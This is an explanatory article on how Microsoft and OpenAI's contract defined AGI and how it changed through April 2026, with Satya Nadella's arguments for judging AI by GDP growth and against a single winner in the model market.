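# Microsoft's leaders on AGI milestones and whether AI will have a single winner

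## Microsoft, OpenAI and the contract that defined AGI

Satya Nadella has been Microsoft's chief executive since February 2014 and its chairman since June 2021. He joined the company in 1992 and ran search and advertising, then servers, then the cloud business before becoming chief executive, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with the US securities regulator. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own models. He co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and joined Microsoft in 2024.

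Since early 2025, Nadella and Suleyman have argued against the way much of their industry talks about its goal. Nadella thinks a company's announcement that it has reached human-level AI isn't useful, that economic growth is the better measure, and that no single developer will take the whole market. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to human-level AI and wants very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control. Microsoft has a stake in these questions. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and for almost seven years some of its rights under their contract depended on whether OpenAI had built human-level AI.

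### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft's AI business has three layers: rented computing, models and applications. Azure, its cloud service, rents out processing power and storage in very large data centers. Companies that do this on such a scale are called hyperscalers. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that Azure's annual revenue had passed $100 billion. Azure and the company's other cloud services grew 41% in the year to June 2026. At the end of that year, Microsoft had signed a further $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet started.

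Microsoft has relied on OpenAI for AI models, but it also resells models from other companies. By 2025 its Foundry service offered more than 11,000 models from firms including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Microsoft did not release MAI-1 preview, the first foundation model it had trained entirely in-house, until that year.

The applications are the part most people know. Office, which Microsoft now sells as Microsoft 365, comes with an assistant called Copilot. GitHub, where programmers store and manage code, has GitHub Copilot, which writes code. The Copilot family passed 100 million monthly users in 2025. A customer who runs a rival's model on Azure still pays Microsoft for the computing, but Copilot needs a good model at a price Microsoft can afford.

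### What the terms mean

As a working definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive work, but rival definitions differ in ways that matter. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A year later, OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A machine could do most of the world's paid work without being a great scientist, or be a great scientist but do badly at much paid work, especially manual work.

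Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across most or all tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. Its maker cannot easily take it back or raise the price afterwards. Nadella usually calls such models "open source". In a winner-take-all market, the leader ends up with nearly all the sales or profit.

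Some developers expect AI to become that sort of market because AI could speed up its own research. A company whose AI can do the job of its best researchers could run thousands of copies, day and night, to build a better AI, which would then be better at research too. A lead of a few months could widen until nobody else can close it, and the leader could spend its profits on still more chips. On this view, the first company to reach AGI wins and stays ahead, so it makes sense to spend enormous sums to get there even slightly sooner. The argument fails if rivals can copy the leader's methods quickly, or if progress depends mostly on things that extra researchers can't speed up.

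### The 2019 contract

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that the obvious way to get it was to build a product, but that doing so would have meant changing its focus. Instead, it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's cloud spending would go to its new investor.

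OpenAI's purpose was to share AGI with everybody, so it could hardly sign AGI over to one shareholder. It sold Microsoft rights to "pre-AGI" technology instead, and that restriction shaped what followed. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the deal did not contradict OpenAI's founding ideals, because the company could choose whether to license any given technology. The first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm also accepted a cap on their profits of 100 times what they had put in.

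The contract stayed private until 2026, when it appeared as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 36-page contract uses the Charter's definition almost word for word. The other half of the arrangement had been public for years on OpenAI's website. According to the passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, the nonprofit's board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI, and such a system falls outside the intellectual-property licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft.

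Once OpenAI's board decided that a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, Microsoft's license would therefore not have covered that system, and Microsoft could not have sold it through Azure or built it into Office. It is less clear what else Microsoft would have lost. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming null and void, while the website passage excludes only the AGI system itself. On the narrower reading, Microsoft would have kept the older models but had to compete with a far better one sold elsewhere.

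The test was vague because "most economically valuable work" has no agreed measure. OpenAI's board would apply it and had an interest in the result, since a finding of AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations.

Microsoft also could not protect itself by building its own AGI. The terms in force before October 2025 barred it from pursuing AGI independently and capped the size of the models it could train, measured roughly by the computation used in training. More computation had been the surest route to a more capable model, so the cap was a sensible way to stop a partner from becoming a competitor. Together, the terms made Microsoft depend on OpenAI for the best models while letting OpenAI's board withhold the most valuable one.

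### The $100 billion test

Microsoft kept investing, and in 2023 the two companies tightened their definition of AGI. The public learned of this in December 2024, when the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given its investors. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) gave the short version that was then widely repeated, in which AGI is a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

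Under the more specific wording that Willison quotes from The Information, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion, so the figure came from the cap on investors' returns. At a cap of 100 times, each billion dollars invested can return up to $100 billion.

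This is an absurd definition of intelligence, as plenty of people said, but quite a sensible contract term. Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI before its investors had been paid. Because the test is set at the investors' full entitlement, OpenAI cannot leave until it has a system capable of earning enough to pay them off. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board handing the investors a check for their capped return, saying goodbye, and going back to running the company for the benefit of humanity.

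The protection had a gap because "ability to generate" is a forecast, and a board could in principle claim that a system was able to earn $100 billion before it had earned anything. In practice the claim would have been hard to defend. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. That article also cites a claim by one of The Information's sources that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, the clause would have limited Microsoft's access less than OpenAI's website suggested. The 2023 agreement was not public when these reports appeared, and they do not fully agree.

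### The 2025 dispute and the October agreement

By 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for turning its subsidiary into a company with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. Microsoft wanted access to OpenAI's technology that OpenAI's board could not vote to end. The AGI clause was central to the negotiations. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's sole power to decide when it had reached AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

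Neither company said much in public. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Nadella tried to play down the stakes after July 2025 reports about the clause, and weeks of speculation followed that the partnership was breaking down. He had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" in February 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement left out who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what test they would use, and whether the $100 billion figure still applied.

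Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research IP, the companies' term for the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP excluded model architecture, model weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and anything to do with data center hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of those, so a verified AGI would have ended its rights to the confidential methods but not to the models.

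Money still depended on the panel's decision, though. Microsoft's license would stay exclusive only until AGI. Azure would also remain the sole host of OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, only until then. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which The Decoder called a significant shift from earlier agreements, and Suleyman formed a superintelligence team soon afterwards. A version of the training cap remained. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would have to stay under a compute threshold. The companies put that threshold well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so the cap was much looser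 than a limit on everything Microsoft trained.

Under the restructuring, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests besides its shareholders'. Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, down from 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and in exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI also gained the right to develop some products with other companies and to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

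### The terms since April 2026

This settlement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In a joint statement on February 27, published by OpenAI (2026), the companies insisted that nothing between them had changed and specified that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same.

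Two months later they replaced the arrangement. The terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 are the current ones:

- Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before, up to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
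- Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains its primary cloud partner, and new products ship there first unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder. By June 2026 other investors' money had diluted its stake to about 25%.

The April announcement does not use the term AGI. Willison took its words about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder came to the same conclusion. They are almost certainly right about the money. But the announcement does not cover research IP, whose term in October depended partly on the panel's verdict, so a small part of the old arrangement may remain.

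Microsoft gave up exclusivity, which would have ended at AGI anyway, and accepted a cap on what OpenAI would pay it. In return it got payments that no board or panel could cut off by finding that AGI had been reached. Microsoft was also less dependent on OpenAI's models by then. By June it had frontier models of its own, and Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described the rewritten deal as giving Microsoft the freedom to compete directly with OpenAI.

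The sums involved are large, although nobody outside the two companies can say exactly how much depended on the clause. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total. In the following quarter it booked $10 billion, or about 11%. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. These totals combine the revenue share, which a finding of AGI could have stopped under the October terms, with other business such as the computing that OpenAI buys from Azure. They also leave out the value of putting OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's products, which was probably the larger amount at risk under the original contract.

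From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose money under its contract with OpenAI if AGI was declared. OpenAI's board still had the sole power to declare it when Nadella dismissed such declarations in February 2025, so he had a financial interest in people not taking them seriously. His argument may still be right, and Microsoft's shares in OpenAI also gave it a reason to want OpenAI's technology to succeed. His statements since April 2026 are easier to take at face value with respect to that contractual interest.

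## Nadella's case for judging AI by economic growth

Nadella made his "benchmark hacking" remark in a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. Microsoft had recently reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year. Patel pointed out that this would reach about $130 billion in four years if the trend held, and asked what Microsoft would do with so much machine intelligence.

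Nadella said to look at GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, before looking at Microsoft's revenue. If intelligence was about to become abundant, he argued, GDP growth should be the first sign. Developed countries were growing at about 2% a year, so he thought people who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution should wait for growth to match. He called a company's own claim to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%."

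Nadella was speaking off the cuff, and his numbers are loose. Just before citing 10% growth, he mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world. He suggested that developed countries' 2% growth would be roughly zero after inflation, which is wrong, because the 2% that economists usually quote already excludes inflation. Still, any of the growth rates he proposed would be an enormous change. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth, but in a little over seven at 10%. Patel calculated that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion means an extra $10 trillion of output every year.

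### Why a company's own milestone proves little

Nadella gave the milestone remark one sentence, but the argument is easy to fill in. Benchmark hacking means getting a high score on a test without getting much better at what the test is meant to measure. Declaring AGI is even easier, because the company can choose the test, decide when to run it and announce the result. The company also benefits from the announcement, which attracts investors, customers and staff. In OpenAI's case, a declaration would also have changed its contract with Microsoft.

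OpenAI can also change its definition of AGI. Its Charter, its 2019 description and its $100 billion profit test each set a different standard, so the company could choose whichever suited it.

GDP is much harder to game, because Microsoft can't make the world economy grow by 10% by changing the definition of growth. National statistics offices calculate GDP from sales, wages and spending across the whole economy, and they have no stake in whether an AI company raises more funding.

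This is a good argument against letting companies grade themselves, but a weaker one for using growth as the measure, because an independent panel with a test fixed in advance would also address the complaint. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a panel eight months later, although they didn't publish the test. Nadella's case for GDP also needs the claim that what matters about AI is its effect on the economy.

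Nadella told Patel that the big winners would be the industries that use AI rather than technology companies. AI would become a cheap and abundant commodity, firms everywhere would produce more with it, and the economy would grow faster. The technology industry would then be fine, because it would be selling to a richer world. This is also a reason not to judge AI by AI companies' sales, since a retailer that cuts its advertising budget to pay for chatbots adds to an AI company's revenue but may not make the economy any bigger.

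Earlier in the same interview, though, Nadella named hyperscalers, which include Microsoft, as one of the places where he was confident AI would create value.

### Moving work and the horses

Nadella's second reason for distrusting AGI milestones is that cognitive work changes. Late in the interview, Patel asked whether a machine would ever automate all cognitive labor, meaning anything that anybody can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definition. "Cognitive labor is not a static thing," he said. Sorting email is cognitive labor today, and he would happily leave it to an AI agent. The agent might then give him three drafts that needed his attention, and reviewing them would be a new, higher-level job.

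Patel asked whether AI would ever get to that second job. "It may," Nadella said, but then there would be a third. He said tools had changed what counts as cognitive labor many times before, and he saw no reason to think all of it would go away this time.

This is a problem for any definition of AGI based on a share of paid work. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task stops being worth much, and people earn their living from whatever is still scarce. If a developer tests its system against a list of the valuable jobs of 2025, the system might pass while most people still have work, because they have moved to jobs that aren't on the list. If the developer keeps updating the list, the system has to do new jobs each time to reach the milestone.

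Patel replied that horses are still useful on terrain where cars can't go, but nobody employs millions of them any more. He asked whether the same thing could happen to people.

Nadella answered that the comparison measures people along one very narrow dimension. Societies have put a high value on what we now call cognitive labor for only about 200 years. He said that if AI and quantum computers invented new materials, that wouldn't take away everything else people can do. He asked why we couldn't live alongside "powerful cognitive machines" and keep our own cognitive agency.

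I don't think this answers Patel, whose worry was about employment. Horses kept all their abilities after the car arrived, but there was little work left that anyone wanted them for. The tools in Nadella's history, such as the spreadsheet, could not learn new jobs, so people did them. A machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people did, and more cheaply, could take those jobs too. His argument works against the idea that automating today's tasks means the end of work, but not against AGI itself, which would also match people at work that nobody has thought of yet.

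Earlier in the conversation, Patel argued that 10% growth probably depends on something like AGI, since tens of trillions of dollars of extra value is comparable to all the wages in the world, which he put at about $60 trillion. Nadella didn't dispute this. He said that a democracy can't stay stable if capital earns a return and labor earns none, so societies will have to find new kinds of work to value, such as physical therapy. He admitted that this might be naive, and his argument leaves open whether societies will manage it.

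### What he does and doesn't deny

People often take this to mean that Nadella thinks human-level AI is impossible. In his summary of the interview, Patel promised an explanation of why Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI". After a second interview that November, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, drew the same conclusion from his answer to a question about models that keep learning on the job.

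When asked whether AI could take over the next level of cognitive work, Nadella said it might. He told Patel in February that an AI takeoff, in which systems improve too fast for anyone to control, "may be a real problem". But he thought the courts would be a problem sooner, because no society would let a person escape blame by saying the AI did it. Somebody has to be liable before a company can deploy such a system, and he called the law perhaps the biggest limit on how fast powerful AI would spread.

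In the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella started from the premise that AI may be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution. He was optimistic that scaling laws, the pattern in which models improve predictably with more computing power, would continue to hold. But he preferred to think of AI as a tool. He borrowed the phrase "cognitive amplifier" from the computer scientist Raj Reddy and noted that many earlier tools also did things that only people had done before.

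Nadella rejects only the ideas that AGI is a line a company crosses and then announces, and that people will have nothing left to do after that. By November 2026 he was calling himself "AGI-pilled" about the economy, according to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

### Revenue as a governor

In February 2025, Patel suggested to Nadella that if 10% growth is possible, a company that sells computing power should presumably be building as fast as it can. He asked whether Microsoft should be spending $800 billion rather than $80 billion, since an extra $10 trillion a year would be at stake.

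Nadella agreed with the logic but said he wouldn't act on it because supply and demand have to match at some point. He watches Microsoft's inference revenue, the money customers pay to run trained models, and called it a "governor", after the device that limits an engine's speed. Microsoft builds data centers, sells the use of them, checks that customers are paying, and then builds more. Supply and demand needn't balance at every moment, but he wants proof that yesterday's capital has turned into today's demand. With that proof, he would be willing to increase investment, "maybe exponentially".

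Patel thought this was inconsistent with Nadella's record. He noted that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, before there were any products to sell, and that railway builders didn't wait for ticket revenue either. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella said.

Nadella also had a plan to limit Microsoft's losses. He wanted data centers that could both train the next big model and serve it to customers around the world, so that the machines would earn money from either use. He expected other companies and some countries to build too much, which would push prices down, and he said he was thrilled to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. Microsoft did go ahead with the leasing, but it is unclear whether it got low prices.

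Patel and Nadella disagree about how the value of AI grows. If each model is somewhat more useful than the last, revenue from today's models is a decent guide to how much to spend on tomorrow's. But if value jumps once a model can do a whole job by itself, revenue from GPT-4 is a poor guide to what its successor will earn, and a company that waited for the revenue would be short of computing power when it mattered most. Tying spending to revenue, as Nadella proposes, protects Microsoft from building for customers who never come but makes such a shortage more likely.

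### When the growth should arrive

In February 2025 Nadella gave a growth figure but no date for reaching it. A month later he was still saying that success in AI should show up in global growth, according to *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), the venture capital firm Madrona's summary of his talk to the firm. He also thought AI was at a very early stage, like graphical interfaces before Office or the web before search, when nobody yet knew which products would matter.

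In the November 2025 interview, Nadella told Patel that economic growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after about 70 years of diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through ordinary businesses. He said AI might take 20 or 25 years, because even if people get the technology quickly, growth won't come until the work itself changes.

He had given an example of this in February. Before personal computers, multinational companies made sales forecasts by fax. Somebody copied the faxes into an interoffice memo, other people entered numbers, and a forecast came out perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Then somebody emailed a spreadsheet and asked everyone to edit it. The spreadsheet was a better calculator, but most of the gain came from getting rid of the old process. Nadella expects AI to change office work in the same way, and expects managers to find the change hard.

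This is a reasonable account of why growth might lag behind technology, but it makes his benchmark nearly useless for judging AI now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, 20 to 25 years ends between 2042 and 2047. Growth of 2% in 2026 would fit equally well whether AI is overrated or is as important as Nadella hopes but most companies haven't reorganized yet.

In 2026 Nadella increasingly treated economic growth as a condition for the AI boom to end well. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he said AI would look like a bubble if the benefits stayed with technology companies. In June, at a live recording of the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, he said it wouldn't end well if companies kept boasting about their models while the economy grew at 2%. According to the summary published with the transcript, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and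 the A.I. Economy* (2026), he kept 10% growth as his benchmark for AGI. He added that the economy would reach that rate only when the cost of extra tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for, matched the value of what they produced.

That month he told Latent Space (2026), a podcast for AI engineers, that test scores matter but "the true eval" is whether people can do things with AI that they value. He thought the industry had underestimated how complicated it is to get that value in the real world.

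Nadella made this case most bluntly on CNN on July 26. Fareed Zakaria asked whether AI was in a bubble, noting that OpenAI had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars while earning a fraction of that. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nadella didn't deny it. He said that productivity gains had to become broad GDP growth, and that otherwise "we're not going to have this movie end well."

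That same weekend, Stanciuc notes, Business Insider reported Microsoft executives as saying that the company was so short of computing power that Copilot got it before Azure customers did. By the first of Nadella's two governors, Microsoft had reason to build more, because demand for its computing exceeded supply. By the second, he was still waiting for the economy-wide growth on which he thought the boom depended. A company can keep building to meet demand for years before it learns whether that growth will come.

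### How much intelligence a task is worth

*The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, December 6, 2026) describes how businesses might get from AI to growth. Nadella distinguishes building intelligence, which AI laboratories do, from building with it, which everyone else does. He welcomes the debate about how fast the laboratories should go, given how little anyone understands about keeping ever larger models safe. But he calls a more capable model that nobody uses well a "railroad to nowhere". He writes, "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it."

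His method comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1961 about how long a buyer should shop around. Suppose sellers charge between $100 and $200 for the same item, with every price in that range equally likely. The lowest of n quotes will then average 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars, which is $150 with one quote, about $133 with two, $125 with three and $120 with four. If getting each quote takes $6 worth of the buyer's time, the third is worth getting because it saves about $8, but the fourth saves only $5. A buyer who wants ten of the item saves ten times as much from each quote and should keep going until the twelfth. Searching longer is worthwhile when prices vary more or more money is at stake, but each extra search saves less than the one before.

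Nadella wants companies to buy intelligence in the same way, by asking "how much intelligence the task is worth." For example, a small model might handle an insurance form for one cent and get 97% right, while a frontier model charges 50 cents and gets 99% right. If a mistake costs $10 to fix, the frontier model saves an average of 20 cents a form in corrections but costs 49 cents more, so the company should use the small one. If a mistake costs $1,000, the frontier model saves an average of $20 a form and is worth the extra 49 cents.

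On this view, businesses should start with the result they want, use the most capable model available to find out what the task requires, and write tests based on business results. They should then find the cheapest system that passes, sending hard cases to frontier models and routine ones to smaller models. Some decisions don't need a language model at all. Microsoft and its customers decide when to call a larger model using what Nadella calls decision engines, classifiers that pick from a fixed set of options in milliseconds.

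His main example is a system that Unilever, the consumer goods company, built with Microsoft to process trade claims. The team used a frontier model to create a benchmark, then tuned open-weight models until they produced comparable results at a fraction of the cost. Unilever also kept control of the intellectual property. Nadella doesn't say how much cheaper the tuned models were or how close their results came, and Unilever is a Microsoft customer. But his reasoning is hard to dispute, because trade claims don't get more complicated when a new model is released.

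He goes further and says that a more capable model already adds little to many well-defined business tasks. Automating a routine workflow doesn't require a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a very capable model that isn't aligned may even be a bigger risk inside the company. That worry was fairly new for him. In October he had said he was wrong to think alignment would come with scale, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*.

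In February 2025, Patel had told Nadella nearly the opposite. Patel said intelligence was already so cheap that price hardly mattered to him, and he would gladly pay 100 times more for something smarter. Nadella replied that AI needed to become both better and cheaper. Cheaper cloud computing had let people in India buy far more computing than they ever had when they bought servers, and he expected the same to happen with AI.

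They are probably both right about different tasks. Someone processing trade claims wants a lower bill. Someone trying to invent a new drug may get almost all the value from the smartest model available, because a slightly too weak model may find nothing. Stigler's rule of spending more where the stakes are high covers both cases, but we can't use it to work out how much of the economy's future growth will come from each. Nadella's claim that many tasks need no more intelligence is about work that companies have already defined.

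Companies save money by swapping an expensive model for a cheap one, but such savings on tasks AI can already do won't raise world growth from 2% or 3% to Nadella's benchmark of 10%. Nadella recognizes this and calls cheaper versions of existing workflows only the beginning. He expects larger gains when companies redesign work they built around the limits of human time and attention, as with the faxed forecast. The essay gives a worked example of the savings but not yet of the redesign.

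## Nadella's case that no single model developer will win

Nadella's method of buying only as much intelligence as a task is worth requires more than one seller. If a single company owned the only good model, it could charge Unilever nearly everything Unilever saved through automation. AI would then never become the cheap commodity that his growth argument depends on.

Nadella has predicted that no single developer will take the whole market for models, and he has also said that society must not let one do so. In February 2025 he made the prediction but said very little about what society should allow. By November 2026 he was describing what would happen to companies and elections if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

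### Four checks on a runaway model

When Patel asked in February 2025 where AI would create value, Nadella was confident about hyperscalers but found the rest "a little fuzzy". He said of a winner-take-all model, "I just don't see it." He also said that knowing which markets have a single winner is, in some sense, everything, and gave four reasons why the market for models would not have one.

Business buyers want several suppliers. When Nadella started working on Azure, Amazon had a large lead in cloud computing, and investors told him it had already won. He had competed with Oracle and IBM for corporate customers, so he didn't believe them. A company that runs everything on one supplier's system has little recourse if that supplier raises prices or has an outage, so its IT department will pay for a second one. Azure only had to be one of the suppliers. Nadella expects businesses to buy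 AI models the same way.

Nadella's argument that buyers will want more than one supplier is the best supported of the four, because he watched it happen in cloud computing. Those buyers had an alternative, since Azure could do roughly what Amazon's cloud did. A bank may also want two model suppliers, but if only one model can do the job it needs, it will buy that one even if it dislikes the price. Buyers can therefore prevent a single winner only as long as the second-best model is close to the best.

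Nadella also expects open-weight models to keep any closed model from taking the whole market, and he bases this on Microsoft's experience with Windows. He said one of the big lessons he learned there was that a closed-source operating system will always get an open-source complement. In AI, he expects perhaps a few closed models and definitely an open one. Customers who can download a decent model for free will pay only so much for a better one.

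Windows is a mixed precedent for open source as a check on a single winner. Linux, which is free and open source, stopped Microsoft from owning all of computing by taking over most of the world's servers, but Windows held a near-monopoly on personal computers for decades, even though Linux was free there too. Unlike Linux, which programmers could write a piece at a time, a frontier model takes an enormous training run, so open models remain a check only while somebody is willing to pay for such runs and give away the result.

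In one sentence about governments, Nadella said that if AI is as powerful as people make out, the state is "not going to sit around" while private companies spread it all over the world. That is probably true, but governments can be slow. The United States sued Microsoft in 1998, when Windows already dominated the PC market. A judge ordered the company's breakup in 2000, and an appeals court threw out the order a year later. A government might also prefer a single developer, which would be easier to supervise and perhaps more useful against rival countries.

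Nadella's last argument against a single winner is that models need the cloud. An AI agent that works for hours needs storage for what it has done so far and ordinary processors to run the programs it uses, as well as AI chips to run the model. Nadella thinks models will always be tied to hyperscale computing, so he said the extreme case of one person running away with one model "and building it all may not happen."

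The argument supports "may not", which is a much weaker claim than "I just don't see it". Needing the cloud limits how much money a winning developer keeps, but not how many developers win, since one company could have every customer in the world and still rent its computers from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Nadella made an exception for consumer products. He said ChatGPT had "real escape velocity" and was always in the top five when he looked at the App Store. OpenAI had turned an early lead in models into a lead in apps. His main check on a single winner was that corporate procurement departments insist on a second supplier, and individual consumers face no such requirement. Among businesses, he expected different winners in different categories, so one company could still dominate a category such as legal software.

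Patel objected that people could also have called the cloud a commodity, since it's fundamentally just a chip and a box, but Microsoft makes excellent margins on it. "At scale, nothing is commodity," Nadella replied. In the early days most people thought cloud providers would be like the small web-hosting firms, which weren't great businesses, but running the world's computing in more than 60 regions took know-how that others found very hard to duplicate. He said he had only been asking whether there would be one winner, and that the best business to be in is a big market with room for a couple of winners, including you.

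So even if Nadella is right, the result may be a few very profitable companies rather than a cheap commodity. If years of running data centers give a company know-how that rivals can't copy, years of training frontier models might too. Patel had also suggested that an AI that helps build better AI would entrench the leader, and Nadella's answer about the cloud didn't address this.

A few minutes before citing these precedents, Nadella had mentioned one that suggests a single winner. In the 1990s Microsoft adapted well to the web browser but missed search. "We all assumed the web is all about being distributed," he said, and the biggest business on it went to Google. He told the story as a lesson about finding where the value is, though it is also a case where Microsoft expected a new technology to have many winners but only one emerged.

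### The winner's curse

Dwarkesh Patel pressed the point in the November 2025 interview, this time joined by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dwarkesh Patel said that models that now did two-minute tasks might soon work alone for days, and developers could then charge thousands of dollars for what was really a coworker. He also said that scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, data, memory, permissions and checks, would matter less as the models improved. He asked why the developers wouldn't take all the margin.

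Nadella said that time would tell, and then made the case for the other side. A model company "may have a winner's curse", because after all its work and innovation it is "one copy away" from seeing the model become a commodity. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer spends a great deal on research and computing and releases the best model available.
2. Other companies soon get hold of something comparable. Nadella thinks there will always be a fairly capable open-weight model, and plenty of checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that others can build on.
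3. A company that already has the data and the scaffolding takes one of these checkpoints and trains it further on that data.
4. It moves most of its work to the cheaper model and uses the expensive one only where it has to.
5. The developer must cut its price or lose the business, perhaps before it has earned back what it spent. Most of the value goes to the company with the data and the scaffolding.

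He gave the example of GitHub Copilot's "auto" setting. The programmer pays for a subscription, and the software chooses among different companies' models for each request. Microsoft has since extended this approach with GitHub Copilot Fusion. Nadella wrote in December 2026 that Fusion coordinates several models to get frontier-level results at a much lower cost, and that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had just ranked it first in its index of coding agents. He credited the system as a whole rather than any single model, and added that he had never picked a model himself.

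"Winner's curse" already had a meaning in auction theory. Suppose several oil companies bid for a piece of seabed that will turn out to be worth $100 million to whoever drills it. None of them knows that figure yet, and each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $60 million and $140 million. The estimates are right on average, but if every company bids its own estimate, the most optimistic company wins. The highest estimate averages $124 million with four bidders and $132 million with nine, so the winner overpays by an average of $24 million or $32 million. Sensible bidders therefore bid well below their estimates, and lower still when they have more rivals.

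The developer in Nadella's example may not have misjudged anything, and its model might be worth far more to the world than it cost. The developer loses because others can get most of that value without paying for it, whereas nobody can copy an oil field. A company that loses the bidding for an oil field keeps its money but gets no oil, while an AI company that falls behind can download a model close to the leader's. Economists would more often call this a spillover or a second-mover advantage than a winner's curse. An oil company can avoid the winner's curse by bidding less, but a developer has to keep its methods secret, release new models faster than others can copy them, or build its own scaffolding.

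The curse is worse when the developer's lead is shorter. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month in profit until a good copy appears, and nothing afterwards. The developer breaks even after five months. If the copy arrives after three months, the developer loses $400 million, and if it arrives after a year, the developer makes $1.4 billion. Nadella gave no figure for the delay. Dylan Patel objected that Anthropic's profit margins had risen sharply that year even though there were more Chinese open-weight models than ever.

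Nadella conceded that the idea of building a successful company by wrapping someone else's model had probably been debunked, because the models and their tools had become so good. But he thought Microsoft's scaffolding went deeper than a wrapper. For Excel Agent, for instance, Microsoft teaches the model Excel's own tools and gives it access to the formulas, instead of having it look at a picture of the spreadsheet as a person would. This lets the model find and fix its own mistakes.

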